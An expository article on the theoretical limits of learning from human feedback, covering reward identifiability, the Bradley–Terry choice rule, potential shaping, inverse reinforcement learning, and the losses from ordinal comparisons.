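# Theoretical limits of learning from human feedback: identifiability and error detection

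## Background: how a system learns from human judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one when they see it. People called raters compare or score the system's outputs. Developers fit a model to those judgements, then train the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can infer from data, asks whether the judgements are enough to determine what people want, and whether a learner can use them to detect errors in the outputs or in the feedback itself.

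### From one comparison to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another said that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, but that political positions change and it would be worth checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, and the learner receives only that preference. The rater may have cared about the correct name, the caution or just the fuller reply, but the label is the same in each case.

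Developers use many comparisons, in each of which a person preferred one answer to another, to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. They adjust it until the preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. Then they train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers from the reward model.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled this loop up to deep neural networks, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. About an hour of this taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that would be hard to capture in a hand-written scoring formula.

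*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version for language models that later work builds on. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate, for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own outputs per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and the reward model learned from every pair in each ranking. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The score for each answer was the reward model's output minus a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model. The penalty is there because training hard against an imperfect reward model leads to bad answers that score well. Raters preferred the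 outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Rewards, policies and regret

A reward function assigns each output or step a number that represents how good it is. Under the theory's assumptions, a true reward function underlies the raters' judgements. The reward model is an estimate of this function, which nobody observes.

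Some tasks run over many steps, and there the quantity of interest is the return, the total reward over the whole sequence:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A chatbot that answers a single question takes one step, so its return is the reward of the answer.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or say. For a language model it is the probability of each possible answer to each prompt. Write J(π) for the return that policy π earns on average under the true reward function, and π* for the best available policy. The regret of π is then

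regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) use this quantity in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, where they call it sub-optimality. Regret is measured with the true reward, not the reward model, so a policy can score very well on the reward model and still have a large regret.

### The choice rule

Raters report picks, not rewards. To get from one to the other the learner has to assume a choice rule, a link between what a rater values and which option the rater picks. Nearly all of RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

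P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The log-odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal A's reward minus B's. Raters split evenly between two equally good answers. They pick the better answer 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

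A temperature parameter T adjusts how sharply choices follow rewards. It divides the reward difference, so the exponent becomes −(r(A) − r(B))/T. At T = 3, a reward gap of 3 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, the same as a gap of 1 at T = 1. When T is close to zero, the rater almost always picks the better option, and when T is very large, the rater picks each option about half the time. Many papers write β for 1/T and treat β as a measure of how reliable a rater is.

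*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a rater perceives each option's reward plus some random error and picks whichever looks higher. The formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, but not if their distribution has another shape.

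The Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about how people judge, and its users have had to adjust it. Under the formula, the chance that a rater picks the worse option approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues did not think this held for their raters, so they assumed that 10% of responses were random, which caps the probability of picking the better clip at 95%. Disagreement between raters is a harder problem. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry reward function treats the remaining disagreement as noise around a shared standard, although some of it may well come from raters wanting different things. A mismatch between the choice rule the learner assumes and the way raters judge is called misspecification.

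### What identifiability means

If the true reward function is r, raters produce feedback with some probability distribution D(r). If two reward functions r₁ and r₂ have D(r₁) = D(r₂), no algorithm can tell them apart, however much feedback or computing power it has.

An algorithm's output depends only on the data it receives and perhaps on some random numbers of its own. If the data have the same distribution under r₁ as under r₂, so does the output. An algorithm that outputs "r₁" nine times in ten when r₁ is true will therefore also output "r₁" nine times in ten when r₂ is true. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the extra data also have the same distribution in both cases.

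A reward function is identifiable when unlimited feedback would determine it, except for differences that do not matter for its intended use. The ambiguity is the set of all reward functions that would have produced the same feedback.

Bradley–Terry comparisons cannot fully determine rewards, because adding 10 to the reward of every answer leaves the differences between rewards, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. Christiano and colleagues called the position of their rewards "underdetermined" and normalized them to average zero; Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written answers averaged zero. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward function becomes unique once the value of one reference option is known. If that value is chosen by convention, however, the choice only sets the zero point of the scale. The unit of the scale is also undetermined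 unless the learner knows the temperature T, because doubling both T and all rewards leaves every probability unchanged.

Feedback can leave the reward function ambiguous, and whether this matters depends on what the reward function is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a precise condition. Let f(R) be the feedback that reward function R would generate in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what the developer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂) for every pair of reward functions. For example, adding 10 to every reward is harmless when the purpose is to choose the best of several answers, because their ranking stays the same. It matters when the purpose is to withhold every answer whose reward falls below a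 fixed threshold, because the addition can lift a bad answer above the threshold.

### Four questions that sound alike

Identification concerns whether unlimited feedback would determine the reward function. Estimation concerns how close a learner gets to that function with the feedback it has. Policy learning concerns whether the learner ends up with a policy that has low regret, meaning that it loses little reward relative to the best policy. Error detection concerns whether an algorithm can decide if a system ever produces an incorrect output. These problems are easy to confuse, and a toy case shows why a theorem about one should not be read as a theorem about another.

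Suppose one prompt has three candidate answers, with true rewards of 2.00 for A, 1.98 for B and 0 for C. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with T = 1, and the learner fits that same model with T fixed at 1.

Unlimited comparisons determine the gaps, 0.02 between A and B and 1.98 between B and C, but not the absolute levels. This does not harm policy learning, because the gaps are enough to show that A is best.

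Raters prefer A to B 50.5% of the time, so with finite data a learner needs roughly 40,000 comparisons of this one pair before that half-point lead is two standard errors above chance. The InstructGPT reward data had fewer prompts than that. With any realistic amount of data, the learner cannot reliably tell which of the two is better, even though the order is identifiable. Again, the policy hardly suffers, because choosing B by mistake gives a regret of 0.02.

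A policy can perform badly even when the reward estimate behind it converges to the truth. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, yet they also construct a problem with four possible actions in which the policy that maximises estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the learner collects. The two results are compatible because the measure of convergence gives weight to the differences that the data cover well. An action that raters seldom saw can keep a badly inflated estimate with little effect on that measure, and the policy will then choose that action. In the same problem, a more cautious policy that marks down poorly covered actions avoids this failure.

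Error detection is a separate problem from all of these. Suppose that A, B and C are all factually wrong, and that A is the most plausible. A rater who must choose between two wrong answers still chooses one. The learner may know every gap exactly and select A with zero regret, which means only that no available answer was better. The comparisons would look the same if A were correct and all three rewards were 10 points higher. Conversely, an expert rater, someone with specialist knowledge of the subject, might label every available answer as correct or incorrect. Those labels would identify the errors but would not show which of the correct answers people would rather read.

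In the abstract theory, too, detecting errors is harder than producing correct statements. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study an error detector that sees only positive examples, which are statements known to be correct. They prove that its task is exactly as hard as identifying the full set of correct statements, which is usually impossible. An earlier theorem shows that producing new correct statements from the same examples is always possible in the long run.

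### Idealised learners and what their limits imply

Much of this theory assumes an idealised learner with unlimited data and computation and, usually, a correct model of the rater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes a tradition in which a learner is a function from finite sequences of observations to hypotheses. The standard of success is often identification in the limit, which means that the learner's guess is correct from some finite time onward, though the learner need not detect when that time has come.

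The encyclopedia's example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time. She guesses that all of them are black until she sees one that is not, then permanently changes her answer. She is right from the start if every raven she will ever see is black, and otherwise from the first exception onwards. If they are all black, she can never be certain of it, or as William James put it, "no bell tolls". This standard requires only that a learner eventually settle on the right answer, with no deadline or measure of confidence, so it is a serious limitation if every learner fails to meet it on a given problem.

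Theorists study such a learner precisely because no real system resembles it. A real system might fail because of too little data, a small network or a poor training algorithm, and progress may remove any of these causes. An idealised learner has none of these limitations, so its failures come from the evidence itself. Karbasi and colleagues give this as their reason for placing no limit on their detector's computing power and for assuming uncorrupted training data. In a parallel case from cognitive science, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that for some possible layouts of the mind's modules, no amount of data on stimuli and responses could tell one layout from another. A richer kind of evidence or stronger assumptions about how modules connect might distinguish them, but a better method of inference would not.

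Impossibility and possibility theorems therefore apply to practice differently. An impossibility theorem shows that every algorithm fails in some case. A real learner is an algorithm with additional limitations, so the theorem applies to it too, as long as it works under the same assumptions. A possibility theorem guarantees only that some algorithm succeeds eventually. That algorithm may need more comparisons than anyone will ever collect, more computing power than exists, or raters who follow the assumed choice rule exactly.

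Limits on learning from human feedback depend on the assumptions used to prove them. Karbasi and colleagues show that an impossibility result for error detection no longer holds if the detector also receives statements labelled as incorrect. Detection in the limit then becomes possible for every countable collection of candidate truths. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons are more informative with Bradley–Terry noise than with perfectly consistent raters, because the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two options are in value. A limit proved for noiseless raters may therefore not apply to noisy ones.

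Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. More careful raters would therefore not remove the problem, though such training may still produce an honest system.

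## What comparisons reveal about a reward when the rater's choice rule is known

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the learner knows their temperature, and comparisons are unlimited. If raters also compare complete courses of action and the system later works in the same environment, the comparisons determine which policy is best. They do not quite determine the reward function, but the remaining ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. Most of the dispute about this result concerns the last two conditions.

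### Grouping reward functions by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of feedback as a function that maps each reward function to the data that reward function would generate. Reward functions that generate the same data form a group, and these groups make up the source's invariance partition. Each group is an ambiguity in the earlier sense, because even unlimited data from the source cannot narrow the group down. The ambiguity is harmless if all the group's members give the same answer to the question being asked.

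Take three possible reward functions for answers A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R₂ | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| R₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A noisy rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model has the same choice probabilities under R₁ and R₂, because the gaps between answers are the same, but different ones under R₃. A perfectly consistent rater, who always picks the better answer, ranks A above B above C in all three cases, so this rater's choices cannot distinguish the three reward functions. Either rater provides enough information to pick the best answer, but only the noisy rater's choices separate R₁ from R₃. That difference matters if the system must choose between giving B and tossing a coin between A and C. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average under both R₁ and R₃, but B is worth 2 under R₁ and 1 under R₃, so B is the better option under R₁ and the coin toss is better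 under R₃.

Anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so no processing of the consistent rater's rankings can settle the coin-toss question. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources always reduces ambiguity if each separates some reward functions that the other does not. They also find that most common sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

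### Potential shaping

In tasks with several steps, many reward functions that look quite different agree on every decision. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the most important family of such changes in 1999 and called it potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step, a is the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential function Φ assigns a credit to each state, which is zero once the task has ended. Each step's reward gains the discounted credit of s′ and loses the credit of s.

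Suppose a robot carries a parcel from the door to the hall and then to a table, where the task ends. It earns nothing for the first step and 10 for the second. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Giving the hall a credit of 5 changes the reward for the first step to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and for the second to 10 − 5 = 5. The robot now gets about half its reward for reaching the hall, but its return is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

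The credits cancel in the same way on any path. Every state along the way contributes its credit once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the two ends remain. The end of the task has no credit, which leaves

G′ = G − Φ(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state. If the door also had a credit of 2, every path from the door would lose 2. A policy does not choose where it starts, so the loss is the same for all policies and the best one stays best.

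### From choice probabilities to the best policy

A trajectory is a complete course of events, from a starting state to the end of the task. If the task never ends, the trajectory is infinite, and discounting keeps its return finite. The proof that comparisons of trajectories determine the best policy has three steps.

The learner first inverts the Bradley–Terry formula. If raters prefer trajectory A to trajectory B with probability p, then

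G(A) − G(B) = T × log(p / (1 − p)).

The formula contains no unknowns on the right-hand side, because unlimited data give p exactly and the learner knows T.

Next, the learner picks any trajectory as a reference and works out how much higher or lower every other trajectory's return is. This determines every return up to one unknown constant, the return of the reference trajectory.

A policy's expected return J(π) is the probability-weighted average return of the trajectories it may produce. Because the same unknown number is added to every return, it shifts J(π) by the same amount for every policy and leaves their order unchanged. It also cancels from the regret, which is a difference between two expected returns. A learner who knows how policies produce trajectories, or can try the policies out, can therefore compute the exact regret of any policy without knowing the absolute level of any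 return.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, with T = 1. The log-odds are log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1 and log(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2. If we set C's return to 0, B's is about 2 and A's is about 3. We can then predict that raters would prefer A to C about 95% of the time, even though nobody has compared that pair yet.

Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories determine the underlying reward function except for the rewards of steps that can never occur and potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state. Shaping is the only other freedom because of what happens when the returns of two reward functions differ by the same constant on every trajectory. From any given state s along a trajectory, the two functions must differ by the same amount on the remaining return, however the trajectory continues, since otherwise the full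 returns would not differ by a constant. If Φ(s) is that amount, subtracting the return after a step from the return before it gives the potential-shaping formula.

If raters could also compare fragments of any length, including an empty one, even the ambiguity from shaping would disappear. An empty fragment has a return of zero, so the odds that raters prefer a single step to an empty fragment would give that step's reward directly. However, it is unclear how to ask raters to make that comparison.

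In *The Feedback-Operator Theorem*, Saravanan studies when feedback determines the ordering of policies, without trying to recover a reward. Feedback determines the ordering exactly when the ordering can be computed from the differences the feedback registers between policies. This can hold even if no reward assigned step by step would produce that ordering.

These results assume that raters see everything that happens and that their choice rule is known rather than inferred along with their values. They also depend on the exact shape of the noise. When a choice probability is near 0 or 1, a small error in it can greatly change the inferred reward gap. A shift from 95% to 98% raises the gap by almost 1, whereas a shift from 50% to 53% raises it by only 0.12.

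The prediction about A and C offers a partial check on the choice rule. If A beat C only 80% of the time, the direct gap would be about 1.4 instead of 3, and no set of returns could fit all three percentages. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general criterion that an exact Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. When they do not, developers can still fit the model, but the result is a compromise. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that this compromise weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the learned reward depends partly on which comparisons the developers chose to collect.

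Passing the check does not prove that the scores measure what raters value. A consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, and it can reverse the ranking raters would give after careful thought. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model even fits data in which nobody judged anything, if a developer draws the "winning" answers from one generator and the "losing" ones from another, independently for each prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the first generator's probability of producing it divided by the second's.

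### When the temperature is unknown

If the learner does not know T, it cannot tell whether the 73% and 88% in the example come from returns of 3, 2 and 0 at T = 1 or returns of 6, 4 and 0 at T = 2. This ambiguity does not affect the best policy as long as T is the same for all comparisons, because multiplying all returns by a positive number preserves their order.

The scale of the reward matters when a developer weighs it against something else, such as InstructGPT's penalty for drift. If all the rewards double and the penalty stays the same, the penalty counts for half as much and training leads to a different policy.

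One remedy is to fix the unit by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a person's reward as a weighted sum of components and requires the weights to add up to 1. If the person's choices imply weight-to-temperature ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the weights must be 0.75 and 0.25 and the temperature 0.5. The convention makes the numbers unique, but it doesn't show whether one person cares more strongly than another.

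Some reward models let the noise vary from answer to answer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies one in which each answer has an unknown average reward and an unknown spread. Comparisons alone cannot determine the level of the rewards or the common scale of rewards and spreads. The paper therefore adds two absolute judgements per answer, which record how often its perceived value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and an answer exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time. If its perceived value is normally distributed, the 50% means that its average is 2, and the 84% means that 0 is one standard deviation below the average, so the spread is also 2.

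### Comparisons within a prompt

Raters of chatbots normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Nobody asks them whether a good poem beats a good answer about tax. The learner can recover the gaps between poems and the gaps between tax answers, but adding 10 to the reward of every poem changes none of the data. There is one free constant for each prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where x is the prompt and y the answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition for avoiding this. All the items must belong to one strongly connected network of comparisons, which in a finite dataset means that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. An item that never wins has no finite best-fitting score, because the fit keeps improving as its score falls.

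For a system that gives one answer per prompt, the free constants c(x) do not change which policy is best, because the user chooses the prompt and every policy therefore gains the same average amount from them. In terms of potential shaping, each prompt is a starting state, and c(x) is a constant added to every return from that state. The constants matter to a developer who wants to know which prompts the system handles badly, or who withholds answers that score below a fixed threshold. Because a reward model's network uses the same parameters for all prompts, it always outputs some reward level for each one, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot show whether that level is right.

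The arbitrary constant matters more in longer conversations, because each reply affects what the user says next, and so the next prompt. Suppose raters judge single replies, and the constant is 10 points higher when the user is upset. A system that maximises total reward over the conversation would then gain reward by upsetting the user. The extra points do not cancel as they do under potential shaping, because nothing is deducted when the user becomes upset.

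### Noiseless comparisons and expert demonstrations

Learners can also infer rewards by watching an expert act, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. The set of rewards consistent with the expert's behavior depends on how the expert is assumed to choose actions.

A perfect expert always chooses an answer with the highest reward. If the expert always chooses A over B and C, the learner knows that no answer has a higher reward than A, but rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit this behaviour as well as 100, 0 and 0 do. Rewards of zero for all three also fit, unless the learner assumes that an indifferent expert would sometimes choose each of the tied answers.

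It is more common to assume that the expert chooses better actions more often but not always, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the expected return from taking the action now and acting optimally afterwards. With values of 3, 2 and 0 and T = 1, this expert chooses A 71% of the time, B 26% and C 3.5%. The log ratios of these frequencies are 1 for A to B and 2 for B to C, the same gaps that a learner would recover from comparisons. For a system that answers a single prompt, watching such an expert therefore leaves the same ambiguity as collecting Bradley–Terry comparisons.

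When a task has several steps, demonstrations leave more of the reward undetermined. An entropy-regularised expert, which is modelled as valuing some unpredictability in its own choices as well as reward, follows the same kind of rule, except that its Q also includes the value of unpredictability in later choices. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that potential shaping cannot affect such an expert's behaviour. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between actions. Conversely, two rewards that depend on the state and action produce the same behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping. Kang traces the result to work by the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002, and its form for entropy-regularised experts to Cao and colleagues in 2021. Schlaginhaufen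 and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend it from finite lists of states and actions to general spaces, including continuous ones, for tasks of fixed length. They find the same ambiguity there, except that the rewards may also differ on events that have probability zero.

Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming that the learner knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. The expert's behaviour then determines the rewards of all the other actions. Kang's example is a well-known model of when to replace a bus engine, in which the cost of a new engine is given, so the learner does not have to estimate it.

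| Unlimited data | What stays open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of trajectories, T known | Potential shaping with equal credit at all starting states | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least the same shaping and the scale of rewards | Not always, if outcomes involve chance |
| Perfect expert, who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
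| Expert with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/T) | Any potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its outcomes | Yes |

*Source: results of Skalse and colleagues. Rewards for steps that cannot occur are left out.*

The last row matters when the system moves to a new environment. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. An expert's behaviour depends only on the average reward, so a reward of 10 for X and 0 for Y looks the same as 0 for X and 10 for Y. If the probability of X rises to 90%, the action is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of outcomes change, demonstrations place no constraint on the value of the action. Raters who compare trajectories see whether X or Y occurred, so their choices distinguish the two cases. The problem does not arise if the reward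 depends only on the state and the action, and not on the outcome.

### Short segments and tasks of variable length

Raters of robots or game-playing agents often see short clips rather than complete trajectories. Researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, usually assume that raters compare the partial return of each clip, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) object in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that partial returns can fail to identify the best policy even with unlimited data.

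An agent that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal does best by taking the shortest route. Adding 2 points to every step makes the agent earn 1 point per step instead, so it does best by avoiding the goal for as long as possible. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the preference probabilities between them stay the same. A learner trained only on such comparisons therefore cannot distinguish the two rewards.

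This is consistent with the positive result, which assumes that raters compare complete trajectories. Suppose one route to the goal takes 5 steps and another takes 10. Under the original reward, their returns are −5 and −10, and raters with T = 1 prefer the shorter route 99.3% of the time. Under the altered reward, the returns are 5 and 10, and raters prefer the longer route 99.3% of the time. A single pair of trajectories of different lengths is therefore enough to reveal the constant. A pair of equal-length clips also reveals it if the agent in one clip reaches the goal early and earns nothing for the remaining time, provided that the learner counts those steps as zero.

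Adding a constant to every reward is harmless in tasks that never end. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward at every step adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 to every return. This is potential shaping with a credit of −10 in every state. In a task that can end, the final state must have a credit of zero, so the credit can't be the same in every state, and adding the constant is no longer potential shaping.

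The problem also appears in experiments. Knox and colleagues report that in simulated tasks of variable length, learning from partial returns performed catastrophically without a workaround, whether the preferences were artificial or human. They suggest this may be partly why researchers so often force every task to have a fixed length.

Their other example concerns the discount factor γ, which Skalse and colleagues assume the learner knows. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, or wait and collect 1.5 points on the next step. Waiting is better if γ = 0.9, when it is worth 1.35, and worse if γ = 0.5, when it is worth 0.75. Comparisons of single steps can establish the rewards of 1 and 1.5, but not γ. This does not matter for a chatbot that gives one answer, since there is no next step to discount.

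### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Knox and colleagues propose a different choice rule, in which raters judge how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall the segment's regret:

regret(σ) = sum over the steps of σ of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

V*(s) is the best expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal action therefore has zero regret even if it turns out badly. A rater who judges by partial return would prefer buying a lottery ticket that happened to win to not buying one, while a rater who judges by regret would prefer not buying.

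Suppose the agent that loses 1 point per step is five steps from its goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual rule predicts an even split. Under the regret rule, the first clip has no regret. In the second, each step leaves the agent two steps further from the goal than a step towards it would have, so the regret is 2 per step and 4 in all. Raters should therefore prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

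Under this rule, unlimited comparisons identify the set of optimal policies for any segment length, even if the learner does not know the discount factor. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the highest-ranked segments are those that contain only optimal actions. Collecting the actions in these segments gives the optimal actions in every state. This requires only the ranking, so the rater's choices do not need to be noisy.

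The guarantee requires more of the raters, who have to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where people lack expertise. Regret comparisons also lose some information about outcomes. With Bradley–Terry noise, they determine how far each action falls short of the best one. The results of Skalse and colleagues imply that these shortfalls leave the same ambiguity about the reward as the noisy expert's behaviour, including the part that causes problems when the system moves to a new environment.

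Knox and colleagues tested which rule people follow by recruiting people online to compare segments from a simulated delivery task, in which the agent earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. The regret rule predicted their preferences better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. This evidence comes from one small grid world, where good moves may be easier to recognise than in specialist work. The researchers suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

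The return and regret rules agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. The best possible return is then the same for both segments and no reward remains after they end, so the difference in regret equals the difference in return. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the rule raters follow makes no difference for a chatbot that answers once, but it does matter for an agent that works through a long task while raters see only excerpts.

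## What is lost when comparisons record order but not strength

A comparison is ordinal feedback because it records only which of two answers a rater prefers. Cardinal feedback also records how much better the preferred answer is. Rankings alone don't reveal this strength, but a learner who knows the noise in raters' choices can infer it from how often they choose each answer. Rankings are enough to pick the best answer to one question for one person, but not when a single system has to serve many questions or many people and improving it for some makes it worse for others.

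### A trade-off that rankings cannot settle

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) give a small example in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*. A language model has three strategies for answering, A, B and C. It cannot tell three queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. The example does not specify two of the utilities (this literature's term for true rewards), so the table uses values for them that meet the example's conditions.

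| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

The last column uses Borda count, a voting rule that here gives a strategy 2 points for each query where it ranks first, 1 where it ranks second and 0 where it ranks last. A wins the vote even though C has the highest total utility. C is a compromise candidate that is not the best on any query but is never bad.

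Choosing A loses little here, since its total is still 87% of C's. But replacing Borda count with a more sophisticated rule does not help. Suppose C is worth only 0.5 on queries 1 and 2 and 0.1 on query 3. Its total drops to 1.1, which makes A the best strategy, but the rankings stay the same. A learner that sees only the rankings must treat the two cases alike, so it does worse than it could in at least one.

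Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can always select the model a developer prefers from ordinal comparisons alone. Their proof uses two models, the first better on one prompt and the second better on another. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm selects the same model for both, and one of them gets the wrong one. In the paper's illustration, one model fixes a dangerous medical error while the other improves spelling and style on two other prompts, so counting wins favours the second model by two to one.

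Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began.

### How large the loss can be

Voting theorists measure this kind of loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the utility of the best available choice and the utility of the choice a method makes. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons, some utility function makes the distortion at least of order √m, where m is the number of strategies. The bound holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and noiseless and the algorithm can request them during training.

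Suppose a model has 100 strategies, and its queries fall into ten equally large groups that it cannot tell apart. Strategy 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for queries in group 2, and so on. The remaining strategies follow in the same fixed order in every group. The algorithm uses these rankings to set how often the model will use each strategy. At least one of the ten top-ranked strategies, say strategy 7, must be used at most 10% of the time.

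Some utilities fit the rankings but make this decision perform badly. Suppose that in group 7, strategy 7 has a utility of almost 1 and the others have almost 0. In every other group, all 100 strategies have utilities of about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the order. The trained model's average utility per query is then at most 0.1 × 0.1 from group 7 plus 0.9 × 0.01 from the rest, or 0.019 in total. A model that always used strategy 7 would average 0.109, more than five times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 50.

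### Testing the premises

Zhao and colleagues treat training on feedback as routing, in which pretraining has already produced a fixed set of strategies and later training only changes which queries go to which strategy. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning can work with a single training example and that pretrained models already contain the reasoning behaviours that later training brings out. This account is still simplified, and nobody knows how to count the strategies in a real network, so √m can't be calculated for any actual system. But the basic failure doesn't depend on this account, because Whitfill and Slocum's proof requires only two achievable models that are better on different prompts.

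The theorem depends much more on the model's inability to tell queries apart. If the model in the table could recognise query 3, it would use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and rankings alone would be enough to teach it this. The full version of the bound makes the dependence explicit. Leaving out constants, the distortion is at least

min{ √m , |Q| / (√(|Q|(log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|) }.

|Q| is the number of possible queries, |Z| the number of internal states the model can sort them into, and |Φ| the number of ways of sorting that training can reach. With a million queries, 10,000 states and log|Φ| also equal to 10,000, the second term is about 6.6, so the bound stops growing at roughly 44 strategies. If the model has a separate state for every query, the second term falls below 1 and the bound says nothing.

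Real models probably do better than the construction suggests. The proof forms its indistinguishable groups by assigning queries at random, so nothing in a query's wording predicts which strategy it needs, whereas the wording of a real medical question usually shows that it is medical. Zhao and colleagues reply that some needs are hard to see in advance, such as the need for backtracking, where a model stops to recheck or revise its own reasoning. They found that the vast majority of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's backtracking on mathematics and logic problems served no purpose, which suggests that the model couldn't detect when backtracking was needed and did it nearly everywhere.

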